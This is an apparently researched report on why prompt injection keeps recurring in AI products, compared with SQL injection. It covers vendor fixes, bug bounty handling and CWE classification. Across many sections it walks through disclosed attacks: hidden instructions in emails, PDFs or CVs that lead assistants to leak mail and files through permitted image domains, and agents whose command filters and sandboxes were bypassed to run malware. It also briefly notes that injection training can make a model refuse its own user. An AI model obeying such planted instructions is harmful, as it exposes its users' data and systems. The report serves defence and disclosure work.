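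Ye and colleagues also examined the internal activity of four openly available models. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to detect the tag from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied it to real conversations in which they had put users' messages under the tag for tool output. It still assigned those messages a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's. In a further 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time when the classifier rated the command least like a user's words, and 70 per cent of the time when it rated the command most like them.

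These results provide needed evidence for the NCSC's argument. The models gave more weight to the style of a text than to the tags that the vendor's software adds, and an outsider can imitate the style without being able to forge the tags. A database with the same weakness would run a surname as a command if it looked enough like one.

The evidence concerns models as companies have trained them so far, and the internal measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. Ye and colleagues leave open whether better design or training could produce a clean separation. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* says that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them. That fits the evidence better than its earlier claim that the problem is "unsolvable".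 No complete fix had appeared by June 2026, when Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Could the flaw become rare instead?

Prompt injection could become a minor problem even if it can't be eliminated. If an injected command worked once in a million attempts, few users would have reason to worry. Ordinary injections had a low success rate in the agent test, which suggests that models have already made some progress toward this, and training has produced measurable gains. This is consistent with the NCSC's position, since David C also recommends making attacks less likely to succeed.

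A correctly parameterised query resists every input, however often the attacker tries, so SQL injection becomes rarer as more products become immune. Training against prompt injection lowers the share of attacks that succeed but leaves every product open to some of them. If one attempt in a hundred worked and attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Attackers can also change their method, as the jump from about 2 per cent to more than 56 per cent in the agent test shows.

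Ye and colleagues accept that teaching models to recognise known attacks works "to a point". Each new attack still needs its own training. This training also makes models more suspicious, so one that has learned to distrust requests to upload files may refuse such a request from its own user.

How low the attack success rate must be depends on what the product can do. A 1 per cent chance of a misleading summary may be tolerable, but the same chance of losing a mailbox probably isn't. Even if models became fifty times harder to hijack, the public list of affected products could keep growing, because a researcher needs only one working demonstration to publish a disclosure.

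### SQL injection after the cure

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, according to David C, about six years after MySQL introduced its fix. The Record names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations breached in the 2010s. David C says that a decade of such breaches led to tools that use the safe method by default, and that the flaw is now rare in websites.

SQL injection has not disappeared from other software. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited it in a file-transfer product from Progress Software. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reports that the security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people. The attacks led to the March 2024 alert, in which CISA and the FBI noted that security specialists had considered such flaws "unforgivable"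 since at least 2007. The agencies urged executives to order formal reviews of their code, make parameterised queries the default in their developers' tools, and check every proposed change for violations.

SQL injection rose from third to second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual ranking by MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CWE catalogue. MITRE scores weaknesses by how many CVE records they account for and how severe the recorded vulnerabilities are. The number of records assigned to SQL injection had risen by almost 1,000, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025).

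The rise doesn't prove that developers became more careless, because MITRE had changed its method and more of the organisations that issue CVEs were recording the type of weakness. The list also measures reported flaws more than actual attacks. Only four of the SQL injection records behind the 2025 ranking were in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection. David C's claim about websites could still be correct, because the ranking covers all kinds of software and does not show how many products are free of the flaw. But the ranking does show that developers were still shipping SQL injection flaws in large numbers two decades after the remedy became available.

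Some of those flaws remain serious. In August 2026 CISA added to its catalogue an SQL injection flaw in Metabase, a data-analysis tool, that had let attackers without an account gain administrator access, according to SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws* (2026). A CISA review published the same month found that 41.5 per cent of the catalogue's entries involved "stubborn weaknesses", types that have appeared in MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. CISA blamed organisational culture and the slow adoption of secure design, as Zorz (2026) reported in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*.

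Developers can also apply a remedy to only part of a program. In 2026 the security firm CodeWall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that the agent gained full access to the production database through SQL injection. Lilli's developers had parameterised the values users sent but pasted the names of the data fields straight into the SQL command. Placeholders generally cannot stand in for field names, so those need an allow-list. According to D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, McKinsey said it fixed the problems within hours and that an outside investigation found no evidence of access to client data.

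### Missing remedies and unapplied remedies

SQL injection now recurs because developers don't apply a known fix, or apply it incompletely. Prompt injection recurs because its root cause has no fix. Most incidents in AI products also involve an outlet, and the vendor may have failed to apply a known fix for that. In the Copilot Cowork leak, Microsoft could not have made the model immune to the hidden instructions, but it could have blocked the outside image, as it had in Bing Chat.

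Like a parameterised query, the allow-list that blocks data leaks through images works because ordinary code enforces it without interpreting the attacker's text. Data can still leak if the list permits a destination the attacker can use, as the Bard leak showed.

Other outlets, such as a coding agent's ability to run commands or Copilot for Word's ability to write in a document, have no such remedy, or none that leaves the product useful. A vendor can narrow these features, ask the user to approve each action, or remove them. If it keeps them, it accepts a known risk, and a later attack is better evidence of that decision than of whether the vendor knew of earlier cases.

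Flaws with no known remedy require research and, until it succeeds, limits on what models may do. If a remedy exists but hasn't been applied, the work is to set safer defaults, check products before release and give someone the authority to insist on both. That work can be slow. With SQL injection, nearly nineteen years passed between MySQL's fix and the Progress attacks. Even if researchers found a complete cure for prompt injection, vendors could keep releasing products without it for years.

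## Why do products that were fixed become vulnerable again?

A vendor can adopt a known fix and still lose data through the channel that the fix should have closed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers got past controls that Microsoft, Superhuman, Anthropic and Snowflake had in place against data theft or hostile commands. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the only clear case in which the vendor fixed a leak and a similar one followed. Most of the other controls failed because they relied on a false assumption.

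### Permitted destinations that pass data on

The usual image allow-list is a content security policy, which limits the sites from which a browser may load a web page's content. The list is meant to keep image addresses containing private text from reaching an attacker, but it works only if no site on it will forward the text to an outsider or store it where an outsider can read it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's mail, files and chats to answer employees' questions. Copilot had such a list in January 2025, when the security firm Aim Security found an attack it named EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it write private data into an image address.

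*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), by Aim's head of research, describes how the attack got past three controls. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the attacker addressed the email's instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed one of Markdown's notations for them. An allow-list blocked requests to the attacker's server but permitted requests to Microsoft Teams, where a preview service fetched any outside address it received. The browser could therefore send the private data to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

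Aim had already found a SharePoint service that could do the same, though the victim first had to accept an invitation. At least two entries on the list could therefore carry data out.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the fix to May 2025. It reports that Microsoft began stripping the overlooked notation and embedded images from outside content, and added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

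The allow-list that Ravia printed has 29 distinct entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a site. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is on it. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that sent data out through Bing.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes this attack. The victim clicked a link to Copilot's search page at a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot followed the search terms in the link as instructions. Copilot's page converted the model's answer to plain text to stop the browser from loading images in it, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The allow-list let that request through to Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address it receives. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) rates the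 flaw critical and says the company has fully mitigated it, but does not describe the change.

All three of SearchLeak's weaknesses had precedents. Varonis had already used a link to give instructions to the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt, and was surprised that this also worked on the business version. In May 2025, Willison had noted that displaying partial answers could bypass GitLab Duo's filter. EchoLeak had shown that a permitted Microsoft Teams service could forward data. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft checked the other services on its permitted list after EchoLeak. If it did, it missed one that could also forward data.

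In August 2026, after fixing SearchLeak, Microsoft patched CoSnitch, a consumer Copilot leak that also began with a crafted link. Varonis had reported the flaw in December 2025, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*.

A permitted site can also leak data without forwarding anything if the attacker has an account there. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from the domain that hosts both Google Docs and Google Forms. A form can record an answer contained in a web address, so an email containing injected instructions could make the assistant write an "image" address that submitted the user's mail to the attacker's form. In tests described in PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, one reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

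Superhuman received the report on Friday 5 December 2025, disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first patch on Tuesday. Its allow-list had covered only part of the problem. The email assistant's web-browsing tool could open any address, and two sister products, Superhuman Go and Grammarly's document editor, also displayed unsafe images. In the demonstration against Superhuman Go, the image came directly from the attacker's domain. Superhuman patched further products on 18 December. PromptArmor reported more findings on 5 January, and Superhuman deployed more patches on 11 January.

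PromptArmor published the Google Forms route the next day. In April 2026 it found that the same route worked in OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that a recent update had turned into a general assistant. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. PromptArmor did not specify whether Codex used an allow-list that included Google or did not restrict images at all. OpenAI may have overlooked an exception or failed to apply a remedy almost three years old.

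Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could leak a user's files through Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the user's own, which could reach only a short list of sites. The API was on that list because Cowork couldn't work without it. Anyone with an Anthropic account can upload files through the API, so hidden instructions in a document could give Claude the attacker's account key and have it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described the attack in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release.

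Anthropic had known about this route since the previous October. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger used it to take a user's last conversation from Claude's chat product. He suggested restricting uploads to the logged-in user's own account. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope, then conceded that this was a mistake. It still hadn't fixed the flaw when it launched Cowork, so the new product was vulnerable too.

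Anthropic's eventual fix resembled Rehberger's suggestion. A proxy, a program that inspects outgoing network traffic, now passes requests to Anthropic's interface only if they carry the session's own credential. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that its engineers had thought of the allow-list as a filter on destinations but came to see each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that allowing a domain allows everything that anyone can do there.

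This fix is better than removing one notation from Copilot's input because it blocks every upload to a stranger's account through that interface, however the attacker words the instruction. But it does not cover the other sites on the list, and Rehberger thought some of the software download sites that Claude's chat product could reach might allow similar attacks. Willison had raised the same concern in June 2025 about an OpenAI coding agent whose default list included 71 such sites. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine also does not protect Anthropic's other products by itself. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack on Claude's web chat that used the same upload service.

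### A rule with an unforeseen path

Ayush Paul found a vulnerability in Claude's page-fetching tool, which limited where an address could come from instead of using a list of trusted sites. Willison had admired the design because ordinary code enforced the limit.

The rule stopped the model from opening addresses it had written itself, but it was based on the mistaken assumption that data could leave only inside such an address. An attacker can write all the links on a page in advance and still learn something from which one the model opens. From a series of these choices, the attacker can piece together a name or an employer.

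Anthropic had some warning that the rule might not be enough. When it released the tool to developers in September 2025, it recommended using it only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive information (Willison, 2025, *Claude API*). But Claude's chat product combined the tool with memories of users' past conversations. Anthropic's ban on following links from fetched pages blocks Paul's path however the attack is worded, but it also stops Claude from clicking through a website as a person would.

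Microsoft made a similar mistake when it let Copilot Cowork message its own user without approval. That would be harmless if a message could leak data only to its recipient, but a message containing an externally hosted image could leak data to others.

### Filters that misread commands

Coding agents run commands through a shell, a program that interprets typed text and starts other programs. Approving every command is tiresome for the user, so many agents have a list of harmless commands, such as those that display a file, that run without approval. The agent's software checks each command against the list before passing it to the shell. This works only if the software interprets the command the same way the shell does.

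Shell languages let one command contain another, and the shell runs both. Cortex Code, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, recognised a permitted file-display command but missed the program nested inside it. A hostile instruction in a code project could therefore install and run malware without the user's approval. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* reports that the flaw was discovered two days after the product's release.

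Cortex also had a sandbox, which should have limited the damage even if the check failed. GCVE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-6442*, attributes the sandbox escape to the same faulty check. When two controls depend on the same reading of a command, a misreading can defeat both. According to Adversa AI's *Snowflake Cortex Agent Security Risks*, the default settings also let the agent fall back to running commands outside the sandbox. Snowflake corrected the check in version 1.0.25, which installed automatically when users restarted the program.

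Willison (2026), in *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, wrote that he had seen such lists in many agents and found them "inherently unreliable". Adversa AI's survey of 11 popular open-source agents for coding or operating a computer supports him. Adversa got past the command filters of 10 of them, using five kinds of bypass. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that some agents split commands into parts before checking them, which helped but left gaps. Only Continue, which evaluates commands in several ways, blocked every bypass Adversa tried.

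The survey measured whether the filters could fail, not how often an injected instruction would cause each agent's model to issue such a command. Continue's result covers only the bypasses in the test. Even so, individual carelessness is an unlikely explanation for ten failures out of eleven. Adversa blamed the widespread practice of checking a command's text before the shell rewrites and runs it. CISA and the FBI had called filtering brittle as a defence against SQL injection for much the same reason. The link filter that EchoLeak bypassed had this weakness too, because Copilot's display rendered a notation that the filter did not recognise.

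### Why a patch leaves the next path open

An email assistant's vendor wants to guarantee that nothing from the mailbox reaches an outsider, but an allow-list only restricts where requests can go. This prevents leaks only if none of the permitted destinations stores or forwards data for outsiders, which depends on software that other teams or companies control. An allow-list can therefore become unsafe without anyone editing it. For example, Google could add a feature to a permitted domain that reopens a leak in another company's product.

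Vendors usually had good reasons for the exceptions. Copilot displayed material from other Microsoft services, Cowork could not work without Anthropic's interface, and following links made the page-fetching tool more useful. In each case, the product needed a service for one purpose, but the attack used something else the service could do. Varonis therefore advises security teams to look for any permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by users. Such a search after EchoLeak could have found the Bing route before Varonis did.

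Anthropic's experience with Claude Code shows the same difficulty in ordinary software. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three ways a project folder could run code before the user agreed to trust it. The model played no part, so this was not prompt injection. Each time, Anthropic delayed reading the project's settings until the user had agreed. After the first report, a review of everything Claude Code read before asking for the user's trust might have found the other two.

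The patches still made attacks harder. In 2023 an attacker could take data from Bing Chat with an ordinary image, but EchoLeak had to get past a classifier, a link filter and an allow-list. Researchers tend to return to products where they have already found flaws, as Varonis did with Copilot, so the public record probably overstates how often patched products fail compared with others.

### Removing the outlet

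If exceptions cause these failures, a product that removes an outlet should not leak through it again. GitHub's Copilot Chat is the closest test of this, because GitHub tried an allow-list first and turned images off only after the leak of June 2025. No image leak from Copilot Chat seems to have become public since. The same is true of Google's Vertex AI page since Google removed images from it in 2023. Both cases fit the explanation, but two cases are weak evidence, and researchers may have stopped looking for image leaks in products that no longer show images.

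Removing a capability also protects only the part of the product it is removed from. When OpenAI introduced internet access for the cloud version of Codex in June 2025, it left that access off by default. But cutting an agent's code off from the internet doesn't stop the window that displays the agent's answer from loading images, which is how the broader Codex product leaked emails in 2026. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, released that June, restricts outgoing requests more widely, but users lose some features.

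A coding agent needs its shell, so its vendor can either keep trying to recognise dangerous commands or limit what any command can reach. Snowflake is now working on such limits with a virtual-machine sandbox for Cortex Code, and has arranged for PromptArmor to test the sandbox before general release.

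## What do vendors do when someone reports the flaw?

Most of the patches described so far began with a report from an outside researcher. By convention, the researcher tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Many vendors pay for valid reports through a bug bounty programme, often hosted on a platform such as HackerOne, whose staff may screen reports before the vendor sees them. A report can fail at several points. The vendor may have no address for reports, may have ruled that type of flaw out of scope, or may fix the product without telling anyone.

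### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products, taken from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They checked standard security contact files, bounty platforms, web search results and each company's own site. They found 168 policies. The other 96 companies, or 36 per cent, had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Of all 264, 40 per cent paid bounties, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and 8 per cent gave only a contact address.

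The researchers sorted each policy into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, and searched for passages about AI. Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers split those passages into 422 units. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 units and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one coded the rest. The team also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025.

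The study's figure of 71 per cent in scope for prompt injection is based on 14 mentions, ten in scope and four excluded. Even if every mention came from a different company, only about 4 per cent of the 264 companies explicitly accepted such reports.

Policies were more likely to put a flaw in scope when they described it by its consequence rather than by the technique used. All nine mentions of improper access to data were in scope, as were all eight mentions of bypassed authorisation, but only three of 11 mentions of jailbreaking were. A researcher may therefore have more success reporting that an assistant leaks customers' email than reporting a prompt injection, even when both describe the same flaw. Vendors that excluded some type of AI vulnerability most often cited a lack of demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or said that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said the results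 could not be reproduced consistently, four accepted the risk as low, and two said that patching was impossible.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively sought AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, added AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.
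- **Silent (115 companies).** Their policies did not mention AI, though 49 of them used platforms whose report forms had a category for it.
- **Restrictive (103 companies).** These were the 96 with no channel and seven that refused AI reports outright.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, and with 359 papers from four security conferences. The policies and papers concentrated on technical attacks, while the incidents more often involved what models produced. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents, and misinformation 15 per cent. This mismatch is weak evidence about prompt injection, because journalists can see an offensive answer but rarely see a quiet data leak.

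Vendors also addressed AI flaws later than researchers did. Google and Microsoft first accepted reports of model theft in 2023, seven years after the first academic attack. Piao and colleagues found a much shorter delay for prompt injection, but they relied partly on an Asana policy clause that they date to 2020. That date is probably wrong, because Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022.

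A company's policy doesn't show how it handles reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was in the silent group, yet it had released a patch and an advisory for a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Companies with detailed policies can also handle individual reports badly, as three cases from late 2025 and early 2026 show.

### Three bounties and no advisory

In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes for vulnerabilities. It runs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs in response to events such as a proposed change. The tool read text from outside contributors while it had access to the project's secret keys and could run commands. Instructions in that text could make the tool publish the keys on GitHub.

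Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University then found the same pattern in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500.

Anthropic's payment had little to do with how severe it judged the flaw to be. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the company raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 after confirming that the attack could also steal GitHub credentials. It then blocked one command and revised its documentation. Guan did not try to fully bypass the fix, but told SecurityWeek that the tool still had much more access than a security review needs.

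Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions and left its tools unchanged. Rehberger had got past the same kind of safeguard in Colab two years earlier by rewording a request.

GitHub at first closed the report, calling the flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, describes replying with evidence from Copilot's code, which contained a filter meant to keep secrets from commands the agent ran. The filter covered only some of the running programs. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" it was exploring ways to restrict. The filter weakens that description, since GitHub had evidently tried to prevent this kind of exposure and left a gap.

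Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review*, the tool's public documentation, now carries a similar warning. It says the tool should be used only on trusted code changes and recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before the tool runs on an outsider's submission. Requiring approval would reduce the danger. GitHub also withholds secrets by default from jobs triggered by changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of a project, but Guan notes that some projects override this default.

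The Next Web found that none of the three vendors issued a CVE or a public advisory. Projects that copied Anthropic's quick-start example got the fix automatically, because the example fetches the current version of the tool each time a job runs. Projects set to use an older version kept the vulnerable code, and their security scanners did not alert them.

### Antigravity's known issues

Google released Antigravity, a program for writing code with AI agents, in November 2025. It was based on Windsurf, a coding tool whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May and published details in August, so he checked Antigravity for the same flaws and found that Google had not removed them.

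Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five weaknesses, including the image leak and a page-fetching tool that needed no approval. By default, the model also determined which commands were safe to run without asking the user.

Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, wrote that another researcher had already reported the image leak and said that Google had classed it as intended behaviour. PromptArmor's article of the same title showed that data could also leave through Antigravity's browser agent. Willison pointed out that the agent's default allow-list included a site where anyone can set up a log of incoming requests.

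Google listed two "known issues" in Antigravity on its website for bug hunters: data exfiltration through indirect prompt injection, and code execution through prompt injection. The rules for AI reports that Google (2023) had published two years earlier excluded known issues from rewards, so researchers who found either problem again would earn nothing. Google said it was working on fixes. Rehberger guessed that Antigravity's release had caught Google's security team off guard.

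Google closed a report of a different flaw within about 48 hours as intended behaviour, citing the list of known issues. The security firm Mindgard had found that a project's rules file could make the agent alter Antigravity's global settings. An attacker's code would then run whenever the program started, even after the user had reinstalled it. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) argues that this was not prompt injection, because Antigravity was designed to take instructions from the rules file.

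Yet in the entry on code execution, Google asked researchers to report attacks that worked with automatic commands switched off, as Mindgard's did. On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the entry on data exfiltration from Markdown display alone to "multiple vectors". Mindgard published its account that day. Google then contacted the firm through the reopened report and said it had filed a bug with the product team.

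Google accepted other reports about Antigravity. On 6 January 2026, Pillar Security reported a prompt injection that could run an attacker's code even in Secure Mode, a setting for cautious users. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) describes two findings that did not involve prompt injection. Google fixed and paid for one that exposed users' login tokens over a network, but did not assign it a CVE. It dismissed the other, a token theft that required the attacker to be on the user's computer already.

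Google seems to have accepted reports more readily when an attack defeated a control it had advertised than when there was no control to defeat. Security teams commonly judge a flaw against what the product promises. Oddly, for prompt injection this means that a vendor with an imperfect safeguard is expected to fix a bypass, while a vendor with no safeguard can call the same leak intended behaviour.

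### Notion's closed report

A public warning about Notion's assistant came months before PromptArmor's report. In September 2025, the day after Notion released its agents, Abi Raghuram described how hidden text in a PDF could make an agent leak a client list through its web search tool. In *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, Willison identified the flaw as an example of the lethal trifecta.

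PromptArmor reported the image leak through HackerOne on 24 December. Hidden text in a job applicant's CV triggered the leak, which sent salary expectations and notes on candidates to PromptArmor's server before the user had answered the approval prompt. HackerOne's reviewers asked for the report in a different format, received it the same day, and closed it five days later as "Not Applicable".

That decision is hard to reconcile with Notion's policy at the time. The policy required reports of prompt injection to demonstrate a security impact, and its example was data leaving the workspace, which PromptArmor had shown. It also excluded reports of unwanted AI responses and of missing best practices in content security policies. A hurried reviewer might have applied one of those exclusions, but neither HackerOne nor Notion has published the reason.

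Researchers who disagreed with a closure had to use HackerOne's mediation service, because Notion refused requests sent to its own security address. Notion also asked them not to discuss even resolved vulnerabilities without its consent. If PromptArmor had complied, its report might never have alerted Notion's security team to the leak. PromptArmor published on 7 January 2026, and Notion contacted the firm the same day and had a fix in production that night. Notion kept both rules in its 23 February policy.

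Screening has probably become harder since then. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can and are straining bug bounty programmes. Microsoft paid a record total of more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from 344 researchers the year before. Apple has capped the number of reports each researcher can file. More reports mean more chances to reject a good one, and a vendor cannot notice that mistake if it never sees the rejected reports.

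### The dispute over disclosure

Guan objects to quiet fixes because users of older versions may never learn that they are exposed. This objection is strong for software that people install, because the vendor cannot fix every copy itself and security teams learn from public advisories which copies need attention. Snowflake's coding agent received a CVE even though it updated automatically, and Cursor published its advisory under a policy that never mentioned AI. Both companies used the ordinary system of CVEs and advisories, even though prompt injection is treated as a new kind of problem.

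A company that runs a hosted service can reply that it fixes the product for everyone at once. Notion's customers had nothing to install on 8 January, and a scanner would have had no version number to check. But a server-side fix protects only future data. An employer that used Notion to screen applicants might still want to search its documents for suspicious images, and it can do so only if it knows what to look for. Microsoft published advisories for the EchoLeak and SearchLeak flaws in its hosted Copilot, so disclosure is possible for hosted services too. Once a hosted service is fixed, disclosure is less urgent than it is for installed software, unless an attacker may already have used the flaw.

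Vendors also argue that they have documented the risk. This argument is strongest for installed tools whose owners can act on the warning. A maintainer who reads Anthropic's documentation can require approval for outside contributions, although anyone who set up the tool before the warning appeared would have to return to the documentation to see it. Google's list of Antigravity issues was less useful to customers because it was on a website for people who report bugs. In a hosted product, the person at risk often has no relevant setting to change. An administrator at a company using Notion could restrict web search or connected data sources, but the employee who opened the CV could not have changed how Notion saved edits.

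Some vendors say that the problem is inherent in the technology. According to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI excluded model security issues from its bounty programme because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. OpenAI had marked the original image leak "won't fix" in 2023. These vendors are right about the root cause, but they can often close the outlet that an attack uses. Notion closed its leak overnight without making the model any harder to fool, and Embrace The Red called the repairs that Antigravity needed relatively simple.

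The argument is stronger for installed coding agents, which need to run commands to be useful. But an agent can review code without access to every secret on the machine, so what GitHub calls an "architectural limitation" is a design it could change.

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Michael Bargury rejects the usual disclosure process for a different reason. After a vendor blocks one prompt, another will soon work, so Bargury thinks calling the flaw "fixed" misleads the people trying to defend against it. He would treat injected prompts like malware. When researchers find a new virus, they quickly publish its fingerprint so that everyone can block it, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft or Apple as a vulnerability in the operating system. Public demonstrations of injection would also let customers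 judge how much risk a vendor has accepted in return for a more powerful agent.

Bargury is right about individual prompts, and Google's added warnings in the Gemini tool are the sort of fix he distrusts. The comparison with malware is weaker as a guide to defence. A malware fingerprint identifies one exact file, but an attacker can easily reword an injection, so sharing the wording protects few people. Sharing it is mainly useful for demonstrating the flaw, and a researcher can do that without releasing a working attack. Rehberger did this with Antigravity when he published the weaknesses and advice for users but withheld the attack details.

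Bargury also sees a role for private disclosure when a flaw is in an agent's architecture. The Notion and GitHub findings both qualify, because the first showed that an edit was saved before approval and the second showed that secrets were within reach of untrusted text. Publishing immediately would have been a modest risk at Notion, which deployed a fix less than a day after its own team learned of the flaw. The risk would be larger for installed software, because attackers could use the details against each user until that user updated. In either case, waiting to publish protects nobody if the vendor has already said it won't change the design.

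Quiet fixes may also keep other vendors from learning about a flaw. An advisory from Anthropic in November 2025 could have warned every company whose agents worked on GitHub, months before Guan's public account in April 2026. Competitors can also publish warnings, as Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did when it found that another Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose a project's secrets.

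It is less clear how much an earlier advisory would have changed, because information about the flaws in both products existed before the researchers reported them. GitHub told Guan that it already knew about the exposure in Copilot. Google had three months between Rehberger's August write-ups and Antigravity's release, and had paid billions of dollars for the code they described. A CVE would have helped users learn of the flaws, but these two vendors needed someone with the authority to delay a release or change a design.

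## Have shared incident databases reduced repeats?

No published study seems to have measured whether incident databases reduce repeats. Any effect on prompt injection has probably been small, because engineers at other companies can rarely learn from an entry which control was missing.

CVE records, which AI vendors often choose not to request, mainly serve the customers of one product. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from a public copy of the CVE and CWE catalogues, includes a November 2026 record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI agent. The record contains the affected versions, a severity rating, the function at fault and a link to the patch, so users know to install version 2.53.0. But its description omits what a hijacked model could do. An engineer elsewhere would have to study the linked patch and write-up to tell whether their own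 product has the same flaw.

### The category for prompt injection

A shared CWE type should let people find related flaws in different products. Two contributors proposed an entry on prompt injection in 2023. In June 2024, 21 months after Willison named the flaw, Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry that became CWE-1427. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that "causes the LLM to fail to distinguish" between users' input and the developer's instructions. MITRE still lists the entry as "Incomplete".

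The entry's title, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", implies that a developer could have made the input harmless, but MITRE concedes in the entry that a model often has no way to tell which language is malicious. MITRE also lists the flaw as a kind of command injection, CWE-77, which is the comparison with older flaws that David C of the NCSC warned against.

Under the guidance for CWE-1427, a different weakness type may be needed when a prompt includes third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Most of the serious cases since 2023 have been indirect, so an analyst who follows the guidance carefully could file them under another type.

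In November 2026 CIRCL listed 29 records that cite CWE-1427. The newest concerns a chat assistant in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product. A logged-in user could get the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. This is direct injection with fairly minor consequences, very different from the theft of a mailbox.

Many related flaws fall into older categories. According to *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), four long-standing types of injection and code execution account for 65.9 per cent of flaws in which the attack passes through the model. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GitHub's security advisories for software that uses language models. Code injection was the most common type, and no weakness specific to language models stood out.

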